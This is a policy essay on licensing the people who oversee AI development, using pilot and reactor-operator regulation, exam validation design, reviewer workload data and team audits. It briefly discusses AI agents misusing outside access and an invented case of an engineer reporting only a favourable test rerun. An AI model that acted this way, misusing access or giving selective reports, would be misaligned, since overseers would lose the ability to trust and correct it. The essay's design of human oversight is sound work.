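Most of the evidence about pilots comes from crashes. On 23 February 2019, Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo to Houston, dived into Trinity Bay, Texas, killing all three people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that someone had accidentally activated the mode used for abandoning a landing. The aircraft accelerated and its nose began to rise. The first officer, who was flying, became disoriented and pushed the nose down into a steep dive. The captain did not take over in time.

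The first officer had a long record of training difficulties. He had left two airlines without completing their courses and had failed to qualify as a captain at another. At Atlas he failed his first practical test on the 767, received extra training and then passed. An instructor from an earlier job recalled that unexpected events in the simulator flustered him and that he would press buttons without thinking. He had also concealed part of his history from Atlas. The NTSB blamed weaknesses in how the industry selects pilots and measures their performance, as well as the FAA's delay in creating a database of pilots' records. Congress had ordered the database in 2010, but the FAA did not complete the rule for it until 2021.

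In this case, his earlier failures were a better guide to how safely he would work than his final pass. A register of AI overseers should therefore record every examination attempt and what went wrong, and each new employer should receive that record. Otherwise, someone could keep retaking the test or changing companies until they passed.

In 2009 USA Today reviewed serious accidents at American regional airlines over the previous decade, and reported that in eight out of nine, at least one pilot had failed several flight tests. To work out how much riskier such pilots are, researchers would also need to know how many pilots with similar records never crashed.

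Even a large difference in risk could be hard to act on. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 pilots have repeatedly failed examinations, and each is ten times as likely as other pilots to cause a fatal crash. If the risk for the others is one in 100,000 a year, the 2,000 would cause one crash every five years on average, while the others would cause about five over the same period. A regulator could prevent that one crash by dismissing all 2,000 pilots, nearly all of whom would never have caused a crash. More training and closer supervision would be a more proportionate response.

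Research on selecting pilots has produced clearer results. In 1996 Monica Martinussen combined 50 studies and found that ability tests typically had correlations of between 0.2 and 0.3 with pilots' later performance, which was usually measured in flight school. An examination for AI overseers might predict performance better because it would resemble the job more closely than an ability test does, but 0.3 is a sensible figure to plan around.

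### Did the 1,500-hour rule help?

The United States has also tried requiring more experience. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain, who had failed several tests earlier in his career, had responded wrongly to a stall warning. Congress passed a law the next year, and since 2013 new airline first officers have normally needed 1,500 flying hours instead of about 250. Some military pilots and graduates of aviation courses need fewer.

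Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 flight hours when they crashed, although the airline had hired the captain with far fewer. The Atlas first officer had about 5,000. So the 1,500-hour rule would not have barred any of the three from flying when they crashed.

Crashes are too rare to measure the rule's effect on safety. American passenger airlines had no fatal crashes between the Colgan accident and the start of the rule more than four years later, so the rule could not have improved on that record. European airlines hire first officers with a few hundred hours, and their planes also crash very rarely.

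Training results are easier to compare. The *Pilot Source Study 2015*, by Guy Smith, Elizabeth Bjerke and colleagues, examined the records of thousands of new pilots at regional airlines. Those hired after the rule took effect had more flying hours, but they needed more extra training and were less likely to finish the course. One possible reason is that many had spent those hours teaching beginners in small aircraft, which gives little practice at flying an airliner with a crew. Another is that airlines were short of applicants and accepted weaker ones. The researchers worked at universities that train pilots, so their institutions had an interest in showing that structured courses matter more than hours. The study gives no evidence that the rule improved training results, but it can't show that the rule made them worse.

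A rule requiring AI overseers to complete, say, 1,500 hours of approving changes might have the same weakness, because someone could accumulate all those hours by accepting an AI reviewer's recommendations.

### Testing the examination before relying on it

Researchers can measure whether an examination predicts safe work when bad outcomes are common enough, as they are in medicine. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken a national clinical skills examination in the 1990s. In 2007 they reported that doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication received about 38 per cent more complaints that the authorities judged worth pursuing. Even this study did not include doctors who failed the examination and never practised.

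No regulator would let someone who had failed a pilot's examination carry passengers for the sake of research. But an AI company could study people who failed the overseers' examination by having them review copies of real changes while a licensed or more experienced colleague made the actual decisions.

In an illustrative study, more than 100 staff, including recent recruits and people from other teams who will probably do badly, take a trial version of the examination. Their managers never see the scores, so nobody has a reason to cram and high scorers don't get different work. For the next six months, everyone spends part of each week reviewing changes that the researchers assign at random. Without random assignment, the best reviewers might get the hardest changes and appear to make the most mistakes.

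The researchers plant harmless faults in some of the changes and record who catches them. They also need to count real errors, because people might learn to recognise the planted kind. Independent reviewers who don't know the examination scores recheck a random sample of the changes each person approved. At the end, the researchers compare the scores with three results: the share of planted faults each person caught, the real errors they missed per 100 changes, and the number of sound changes they wrongly rejected.

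The number of people a study needs depends on the correlation *r* it is meant to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the study needs about (2.8 ÷ z)² + 3 people, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). If *r* is 0.3, z is about 0.31 and the study needs 85 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would require 194.

But 85 would be enough only if the study measured everyone's work perfectly. Someone who usually catches 75 per cent of faults might catch 12 or 18 out of 20 by luck, which makes any relationship between examination scores and work harder to detect. The table assumes that people's true catch rates average 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

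| Planted faults per person | Correlation the study would see | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 163 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 116 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 101 |
| Perfect measurement | 0.30 | 85 |

Fifty faults each, or about two a week, seems a reasonable compromise. But few companies may have 116 people who could do this job. Several companies could run the study together, each using an examination on its own pipeline. The researchers would calculate the correlation within each company and combine the results. This would test the method of writing the examinations rather than any single examination. That may be more useful, since an examination could be out of date before a six-month study ended.

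### What would count as failure

The company should decide before the study begins which results would make it withdraw or redesign the examination. Otherwise it could explain away a disappointing result, especially after spending a lot of money on the questions.

The examination would fail most plainly if scores were unrelated to faults caught. A correlation of zero in a study of 116 people would rule out a true correlation above about 0.18, and an examination that weak should not decide who may approve a training run. The examination would also be hard to justify if it predicted faults caught no better than years of experience or a colleague's opinion, which cost much less to collect.

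Scores might predict who catches planted faults but not who misses real errors. Real errors would be rarer, so a weak link between scores and missed errors could be due to chance. But if high scorers still missed as many as low scorers after the researchers had collected several hundred real errors, the examination would probably be measuring skill at finding artificial faults. High scorers might also catch more faults only because they reject more changes of every kind, which the researchers could check by counting the sound changes they rejected.

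An examination could predict performance well and still set too low a standard. If people who passed caught 70 per cent of the most dangerous faults and people who failed caught 40 per cent, the examination would separate the two groups well, but licence holders would still miss three in ten of those faults. If raising the pass mark left almost nobody qualified, the company would need to redesign the job, for instance by having two people review each change independently.

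The company would need to repeat the comparison regularly, because one good result would not validate the examination permanently. Once people's jobs depended on passing, they would study past papers and take coaching, so scores might rise without any improvement in their work. New AI models would also make different mistakes. Each comparison would need to include some people who had failed the examination, who would review copies of the changes. If the company followed only licence holders, it would soon know as little about the people it had rejected as the NRC does.

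## Staffing, time and authority that a licence does not supply

An examination can show that someone knows how to stop a reactor or a training run, but it can't ensure that the person is awake, has time to look or has permission to act. Separate rules cover these matters for reactors and airlines, and an AI licence would need its own versions of them.

### Licensed people on every shift

Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, only licensed people may work a reactor's controls. Whenever the reactor is running, one of them must be at the controls and a senior operator must also be in the control room. The minimum shift for a single running reactor is two senior operators and two reactor operators. Other staff may not adjust equipment that could change the reactor's power unless the operator at the controls knows and agrees. When workers load fuel, the senior operator supervising them may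 have no other duties.

For newer reactor designs, *Facility licensee requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires each plant to follow its own approved staffing plan. If the plant relies on operators for safety, the company must support the plan with an analysis of how people will perform the work. AI companies could start the same way, by proposing a number of overseers and testing whether that many people can cope.

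A company that wanted two licensed overseers on duty day and night would need to employ 11. An overseer who works 48 weeks of 40 hours, and spends 216 of those hours on the tests and practice suggested earlier, has 1,704 hours left for duty. A year has 8,760 hours, so each post would take about 5.1 people, and two posts would take about 10.3, which rounds up to 11.

A training run may not need that much cover. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, but a paused training run stays as it is, so an automatic monitor that detected a problem at night could pause the run and call an overseer. This would be too slow if an AI agent could do serious damage within minutes, for instance by misusing its access to outside systems.

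### Limits on working hours

In 1999 Barry Quigley, who worked at a nuclear plant in Illinois, asked the NRC to limit working hours, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. The NRC issued enforceable limits in 2008. *Calculating Work Hours*, a set of operators' study notes, gives the main ones as 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, with at least ten hours off between shifts. American passenger airlines have similar limits, and a crew of two may fly for no more than eight or nine hours, depending on when they start.

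Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, a nuclear plant can waive its work-hour limits only if a manager decides that the extra work is necessary for safety or security and a supervisor assesses the worker face to face. The NRC can also relax the limits for a whole plant, as it did at Palisades in Michigan for up to 60 days from January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*. AI overseers would most need similar limits in the days before a release, when a company would be keenest to waive them.

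### Authority in an emergency

The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the captain the final authority on how to operate the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break the general flying rules as far as necessary, but might have to explain why in writing afterwards.

Reactor operators have comparable powers. Plant procedures generally let the operator at the controls shut down an unsafe reactor without asking a manager. The NRC also allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions without its prior approval if the plant must act immediately to protect the public, though a senior operator normally has to approve the departure first.

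Restarting a reactor has stricter staffing requirements than stopping it, since a senior operator must be at the plant while it recovers from an unplanned shutdown. An AI company could do something similar by letting any licensed overseer pause a run but requiring two to restart it.

### Can one pilot manage alone?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly the long middle part of a flight while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned research into whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at work. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on published studies, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety. EASA agreed, and said that cockpit technology must improve before the agency considers the idea further.

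A pilot flying alone would have the same qualifications as today but no second pilot, who usually notices quickly if a colleague falls ill. The monitoring devices that Rutten and colleagues identified detected illness more slowly and less accurately. A pilot woken in an emergency may also be groggy for up to 35 minutes. In one experiment, the waking pilot was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this rule hard to follow. The researchers found no replacement for cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes.

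This doesn't prove that flying with one pilot at the controls is unsafe. The manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned, and at least one experiment had few participants. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told the UN's aviation agency that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety, though its members' jobs are at stake. The US FAA has recently become stricter about smaller aircraft. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, reports that the agency ended a 40-year-old single-pilot exemption covering about 1,250 business jets.

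EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second person, and AI regulators could do the same. A company that wants to replace a second human overseer with an AI reviewer should have to test the AI reviewer first, because it may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

### What an AI overseer would need

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people need the right information, and they must notice and interpret the warning signs in it. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is practical at that moment. An examination can test whether people notice and interpret warning signs and know what to do, but their employer has to provide most of the rest. The paper warns against arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the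 agency, to prevent harm".

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) focus more on tiredness and incentives in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, and say that nobody should oversee work if they benefit from its approval. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but warn that managers could misuse these records to judge employees' performance.

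Both papers draw on research about automation, but neither tests whether its full set of recommendations prevents harm. The rules below are illustrative and based partly on these papers.

| Need | Possible rule | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Overseers approve only what they or a named colleague have examined | Compare the amount approved with the hours logged |
| Records | Overseers can open code, data, logs and failed runs without asking the team | Pick a failed run and ask the overseer to find its records |
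| Power to stop | An overseer can pause any run within the licence, without permission | Hold an unannounced drill on a small run |
| Protection | Managers may not punish a stop made for a recorded reason, even if it was a false alarm | Review the pay and duties of everyone who stopped a run in the past year |

The last rule goes further than ordinary whistleblower protection. US law already forbids nuclear plants and airlines from punishing workers who report safety problems. But an overseer who stops a run that turns out to be sound has cost the company money, and a manager can respond quietly by giving the next important project to someone else. An overseer who repeatedly stops runs for poor reasons should have to retake the practical test.

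### How much can one person read?

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of overstretched reviewers in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. For each change that a person had reviewed, they counted the comments that people other than the author had left on particular lines.

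In early 2024, reviewers made about 4.0 comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026, changes with traces of AI use received 1.4, or 36 per cent of the earlier rate.

The figure for changes with no trace of AI fell almost as far, to 46 per cent, so the fall may not mean that people are neglecting AI's code in particular. Some of those changes probably contained AI-written code too, since many tools leave no trace. The monthly data suggest that most of the fall came from changes getting longer. The average reviewed change had about 370 lines in early 2024, while the average one with traces of AI had about 770 in June 2026. Comments per change fell less, from about 1.45 to 1.1.

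Comments are also an indirect measure of attention. A reviewer may understand a change and leave no comment, and the line counts include files that no one would normally read. Private code at the leading AI companies may get more or less scrutiny than these projects do.

Accounts that submit very large numbers of changes are a clearer cause for concern. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that each had at least 300 accepted changes in one quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024, but only 20 per cent in June 2026. Among projects active throughout the study, the June figure was 44 per cent, so much of the drop came from a shift in which projects the study included.

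To illustrate what rising output means for one overseer, we assume that a qualified person can carefully read 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, or 1,200 lines a day. The median regular contributor in the study submitted about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 100 and 280 per working day. The last row of this illustration is invented.

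| Output of a ten-person team | Lines a day | Share one person could read |
|---|---|---|
| Each writes at the early 2024 rate | 1,000 | All |
| Each writes at the mid-2026 rate | 2,800 | 43% |
| Each directs agents that write 3,000 lines a day | 30,000 | 4% |

In the last case, the company would need 25 full-time readers for ten developers. Alternatively, the overseer could read the riskiest code first. If only 1,500 of the 30,000 lines affected data checks, scoring or agents' permissions, one person could read 80 per cent of them. But somebody would have to identify those lines correctly, and the overseer would not see a dangerous fault in the code left unread.

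A licence could therefore limit how much one overseer approves, as aviation rules limit pilots' flying hours. Work above the limit would wait for another overseer. This might slow development considerably, and companies would be tempted to count a skim as a review.

### One person or the whole team?

Even an overseer with plenty of time may be unable to understand everything. Bodkin and colleagues use "contribution" to mean a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a new training recipe. A contribution might involve several people and hundreds of agent runs, so they think it unreasonable to expect one named individual to answer for all of it. They propose testing the team together.

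An auditor would choose a contribution and study it without telling the team, then hold the short-notice meeting described earlier, which would last about 90 minutes. Between them, the people responsible would have to answer every question to the depth set by the three tiers, using AI only to find and display files. If the team failed, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the contribution until the team had closed the gap. A unit that failed repeatedly could lose its permission to release anything.

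Random audits would quickly expose a widespread problem. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5 per cent would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

No company has yet tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would last three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit.

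In one of their invented cases, a test score moves by six points for no clear reason. The engineer reruns the test with different random settings on another machine, gets a normal result and reports that one. When questioned, the engineer can list the possible causes but can't justify discarding the first result. The team still passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous, because its members understand what they did. An overseer's examination should fail a candidate who approved that report.

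| | Licence examination | Team audit |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | A person without the knowledge or skill for the job | A team that doesn't understand its own work |
| When | Before the person starts, then at each retest | After the work, ideally before release |
| Can miss | Ignorance of work done since the test | Poor judgement, and work that nobody sampled |
| Main costs | Writing and marking examinations, and perhaps 216 hours a year of each overseer's time | About 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit |

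A company would need both to have competent overseers who understand the work in front of them. Audits would probably be easier to start with, because they use real work and would show examiners which gaps in knowledge matter.

One person should still make the final decision. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that each would leave a problem to the other. A reactor crew shares the work, but one senior operator directs it. The licensed AI overseer could likewise record who can explain each part of a contribution, and withhold approval if nobody can explain an important part.

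### Who takes the blame?

Naming one person makes it easier to blame that person unfairly. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person likewise absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators made serious mistakes but were also working with a misleading indicator light.

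In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was there to oversee the automated system, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety assessments and its failure to address how people lose concentration when they supervise automation. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety staff in each car from two to one. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, but prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver could have watched the road and so deserved part of the blame, but Uber's choices had made the lapse more likely and harder to correct.

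Bodkin and colleagues reply that technical staff are supposed to understand and control what they build, and that an audit covers only what they can reasonably know. The team shares responsibility, the organisation has to fix the problem, and managers may not discipline anyone for a failed audit. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

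These replies are more convincing for audits than for licences. A licence names one person and a regulator can take it away, so sharing responsibility with a team protects the holder less. A person also does not really control a contribution if 30,000 lines arrive each day and they have time to read only 1,200.

After an accident, investigators should therefore check the overseer's workload, access and power to stop before they judge the overseer's decision. If any of these was inadequate, the company should bear the main responsibility, unless the overseer had hidden a known problem. Overseers should also have a duty to refuse approval when they lack the time or records to check the work. Refusing must not damage their careers, or the company could pressure them to approve the work and then blame them for not refusing.

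## Deciding whether to require a licence and who would issue it

Until April 2026, everyone who worked the controls of an American power reactor needed an individual licence, however little the plant's safety depended on them. New rules allow a less demanding licence at plants that can control an accident without human help. How much safety depends on the worker could also help decide which jobs in an AI development pipeline need a licence.

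### Lighter licences for some reactors

The new rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes them as an optional framework for a wider range of reactor technologies. If a plant's safety depends partly on its operators, each operator still needs a licence, but the company can design an examination for its own plant instead of following the NRC's standard format. eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* (2026) requires the company to get the NRC's approval for the whole programme and then for each examination. The NRC may let the company hold the examination, but the NRC reviews the marked papers before it licenses anyone.

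These examinations will probably be smaller than today's because the new plants should rely less on their operators, according to *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), the NRC's guidance for staff who review them. The company must still show how it will test each task and list any knowledge it leaves untested. A specialist, such as an organisational psychologist, must confirm that each test method suits the skill it is meant to measure.

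The lighter licence is for plants that meet all five conditions in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026):

1. The plant meets its safety limits without counting on anyone to act during an accident.
2. A risk assessment shows the same for the whole range of accidents analysed.
3. No function needed for safety is assigned to a person.
4. No plausible human error can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure would require someone to work them by hand.
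5. The backup layers of protection are adequate without any important human action.

eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) grants a "general licence" to anyone employed at the controls of such a plant, without an application. eCFR's *Cessation of individual applicability* (2026) ends the licence when the person leaves the job. The NRC can suspend it for one operator without affecting the others. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026) still requires the company to train, examine and retest these operators under a programme that the NRC has approved. Anyone who fails a retest must stop work until they pass another.

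| | Existing plants | Part 53, individual licence | Part 53, general licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the examination | The NRC sets the format | The company, with NRC approval | The company, with NRC approval |
| Who decides that a person has qualified | The NRC | The NRC | The company |
| Longest gap between retests | 24 months for the written paper, a year for the operating test | 24 months | Whatever the approved programme says |

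One company told the NRC that separate examinations and simulators were excessive for operators with no safety function. In its replies to comments, the NRC (2026) refused to drop them, partly because it wanted uniform conditions for licensing operators, which the Atomic Energy Act obliges it to set. An AI regulator would start without that obligation and could decide that some jobs need no examination. The reactor operators in question do have some responsibilities, however. Under the general staffing rule in the eCFR, they supervise fuel loading and approve emergency departures from the plant's licence conditions in place of a senior operator.

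Another commenter wanted the fourth condition to name software controls as an acceptable protection against human error. The NRC refused this too, saying it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as features inherent in the design. By that standard, an AI company couldn't justify a lighter licence just by adding an AI reviewer. It would have a better argument if it kept a training run on computers with no outside connection, because that protection doesn't depend on software judging correctly.

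The NRC is also revising its other rules for operators. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists a new Part 57 for microreactors (very small reactors) and changes to Part 55, which covers operators at existing plants. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, six design attributes would help decide which reactors qualify for Part 57, including how they shut down, remove heat and retain radioactive material.

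The Part 55 changes are part of a larger proposal that the NRC announced in September. The proposal would make licensing control-room staff more flexible, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). Comments are due by 9 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regs Get a Speedy Green Light for Reactor Reviews*. President Trump ordered the wholesale revision that includes this proposal and gave the NRC 18 months from May 2025 to finish it, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The current Part 55 applies until a final rule replaces it.

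### Which AI jobs need a licence?

Part 53 suggests a test for any job: how far does safety depend on this person acting correctly? For an AI overseer, that means asking what would happen if the person approved everything, and whether anything else would prevent any resulting harm in time.

*Reviewing routine code changes.* Automatic tests, other reviewers and later evaluations may all catch a mistake the reviewer misses, and the team can usually reverse the change. A company could test these other checks by planting dangerous changes and having the reviewer approve them all. If the checks stopped all of 300 varied changes, the company could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar changes would get through (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). A general licence should then be enough, and the company could examine its own reviewers under an approved programme.

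But a few changes affect the protections themselves, such as an agent's permissions or the program that scores safety tests. One bad approval could disable the check meant to catch the next mistake, and a pipeline where that can happen would fail the fourth condition. The people who approve these changes should hold individual licences.

The person who approves the largest training runs should hold an individual licence until the company can show that its other protections would catch faults that its evaluations can't detect. Since an automatic monitor can pause a run, the lighter licence might be enough for approving a large run if the model can't reach outside systems during training and a separate team will evaluate it thoroughly afterwards. But neither precaution helps much if the training data has given the model a fault that the evaluations miss, and after spending months and a great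 deal of money on the run, the company will be reluctant to start again.

*Deciding on release.* If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw the model, but only after people have used it. Few checks remain at this stage to catch a mistake, so the case for requiring an individual licence is strongest for this job. A chief executive without a licence could still delay a release, but couldn't order one until a licensed overseer had approved it.

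Release is also the hardest of the three jobs to examine, because it depends most on judgement that examiners have no agreed standard for marking. A licence could require candidates to recognise missing or misleading evidence, but it couldn't guarantee that they would decide wisely when sound evidence is ambiguous.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of competence. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, at least two such people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act doesn't require overseers to pass an examination.

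Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and education. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also shares Langer and colleagues' concern that training records don't show whether an overseer can correct the system. In one study Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and excessive trust in the AI accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made while using it.

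Laws on developing the most powerful models apply mainly to companies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which several leading developers have signed, calls for "adequately qualified" outside evaluators and recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release. None of the duties the paper describes includes examining an individual. An Illinois law will add annual independent audits of companies from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison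 Foerster.

California's law could still support a licence indirectly. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer must keep the promises in its own framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Such a developer could promise that only people who had passed an outside examination would approve changes to its safety checks, and the state could enforce that promise. The developer could later withdraw the promise, but would have to publish the change and its reasons.

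### Voluntary certificates and licences for engineers

Several organisations already offer voluntary certificates in AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has a 100-question multiple-choice examination on AI law, risk and governance. ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage computer systems, sets 90 multiple-choice questions for experienced auditors who want to audit AI. These certificates are useful evidence that someone can write a policy or plan an audit. But neither examination includes a practical test in which the candidate has to stop anything, and because each has to suit candidates from many employers, neither can cover how one company's scoring program treats a broken run.

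In 2024 the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed a compulsory licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. AI engineers would agree on technical standards for each kind of product and police their own profession, much as doctors do. Sharma wanted to move control over the design of AI from companies to engineers. An engineer who could lose a licence for building something dangerous would have a strong reason to refuse, and the company couldn't give the work to an unlicensed engineer instead. This benefit doesn't depend on how well the examination predicts performance, but it would be small if the company could easily find another licensed engineer willing to do the work.

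Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of the idea but doubted it was feasible. A licence for overseers would be much narrower than Sharma's, which would cover everyone who builds a commercial product, including people whose mistakes others would easily catch. The software engineers' licence showed that there is little interest in an examination most people don't need for their jobs. It's also unclear whether Sharma's licence would cover a model that a company built only for its own research.

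### Who should issue it?

A government agency can forbid unlicensed work, demand records and publish its decisions, and it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill to survive. Its main difficulty would be hiring, because most US civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute has still managed to recruit researchers from those companies.

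A professional body would find it easier to recruit practitioners to write a syllabus, but those practitioners might use the body to protect themselves from competition. North Carolina's dental licensing board, made up mostly of practising dentists, sent dozens of letters telling people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, which they often did for less than dentists charged. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it. No comparable profession of AI overseers exists yet, so a professional body would probably begin with members from a handful of companies.

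Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a third arrangement, in which the government licenses private regulators and companies must hire one. Private examiners could pay higher salaries than a government agency and might adapt faster. But if companies chose their examiners, the most lenient would attract the most customers.

There is good evidence that who pays auditors affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories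 went on to cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Its results also may not fully apply to examining AI overseers, which takes more judgement than measuring emissions.

The fourth possibility is for the company to examine its own staff under outside inspection. This is cheap and uses the people who know the pipeline best. It suits jobs where other protections would catch a mistake. However, the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a company's own account when an honest account would delay its product.

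For individual licences, a combination of a government agency and private examiners seems best. The agency would grant and suspend licences, keep the register and hear appeals. It would assign examiners to companies at random, pay them from a fee charged to the whole industry and recheck some of their results. General licences would follow the Part 53 model, with the company examining its own staff and the agency inspecting.

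### The case against a licence

The most obvious objection is cost. If 40 overseers each spent the 216 hours a year suggested earlier on tests and practice, the total would be 8,640 hours, the equivalent of four and a half full-time people. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could afford this, though delays while people waited for examinations might cost it more. Economists have also found that licensing often does more harm than good. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated in 2023 that it reduces the value an occupation creates for workers and customers by about 12 per cent on average. But they studied occupations that some US states license and others don't, where mistakes are seldom catastrophic. Their result is therefore a good reason to license few AI jobs, but much weaker evidence about whether to license the most dangerous ones.

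Examinations would burden smaller companies more. If writing and updating one takes 2,000 hours a year whatever the company's size, a company with 40 overseers would spend 50 hours per overseer, and a start-up with five would spend 400. It would be better to set the threshold for requiring a licence by the model's abilities or the computing power used to train it than to exempt developers with low revenue. California reserves its stricter duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a start-up with wealthy investors could train a powerful model before selling anything. Small companies should also get a shared bank of questions and a subsidy.

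There may also be too few experts to conduct the examinations. If the industry had 200 people to license and each examination took three examiners three days, the first round would need 1,800 days of work, or about nine full-time examiners for a year. That seems manageable, but licensing every engineer in the industry would not be. The examiners would probably be among the people best able to do safety research, so examining would leave them less time for it. A regulator could limit this by licensing one job at a time.

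Some readers of Schneier's blog predicted that licensed engineers would form a "closed shop" and keep others out. Large AI companies could do this by filling the syllabus with their own methods. A rival with a safer but unfamiliar design would then struggle to get its staff licensed. Tailored examinations would help, because candidates would answer questions about their own pipeline. The agency should also publish pass rates by employer, open the general part of the examination to anyone, and keep company representatives in a minority on the committee that sets the examination.

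Another reader, Petri Aukia, pointed out that licensing works best in slow-moving fields, and that in a fast-moving one it would mean teaching outdated skills. Part 53 partly answers this. Under it, the NRC approves each plant's method for writing an examination and expects the plant to update its list of required knowledge when equipment or procedures change. But a regulator that took a year to approve each new method would fall behind an AI company. To keep up, the regulator would have to approve minor revisions within days or check them afterwards.

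ACM's fear that a licence would give false reassurance applies here too. A disclaimer on the licence would be easy to ignore, so the agency should also publish how often licence holders miss planted faults. A statement such as "Licensed overseers miss about one dangerous fault in ten" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than a licence alone. Even then, the licence could do more harm than good if companies used it to argue for weaker safety rules elsewhere.

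A licensing requirement in one country also wouldn't bind developers in another. A government could require approval by a licensed overseer for any model sold in its market, but that wouldn't apply to a model used only inside a foreign company.

### A trial in stages

A regulator can decide on this in stages. The illustrative trial below starts with changes to safety checks, because examiners can plant faults in them and mark the results clearly. Release matters most but comes last, because a bad examination for that job could give false confidence in the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

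| Stage | What happens | When to stop or redesign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Six months | Volunteers take the examination, with no effect on their jobs | Scores don't predict who catches faults in the validation study |
| 2. One year | At a few companies, half the teams need a licensed overseer to approve changes to safety checks | Those teams miss as many faults as the others, or urgent safety fixes take more than a day longer |
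| 3. Three years | The law requires licences for those changes and for the largest training runs | Companies avoid the rule by relabelling changes, or there are too few examiners for fair retakes and appeals |
| 4. Later | The requirement extends to release decisions | Independent examiners often disagree about who should fail |

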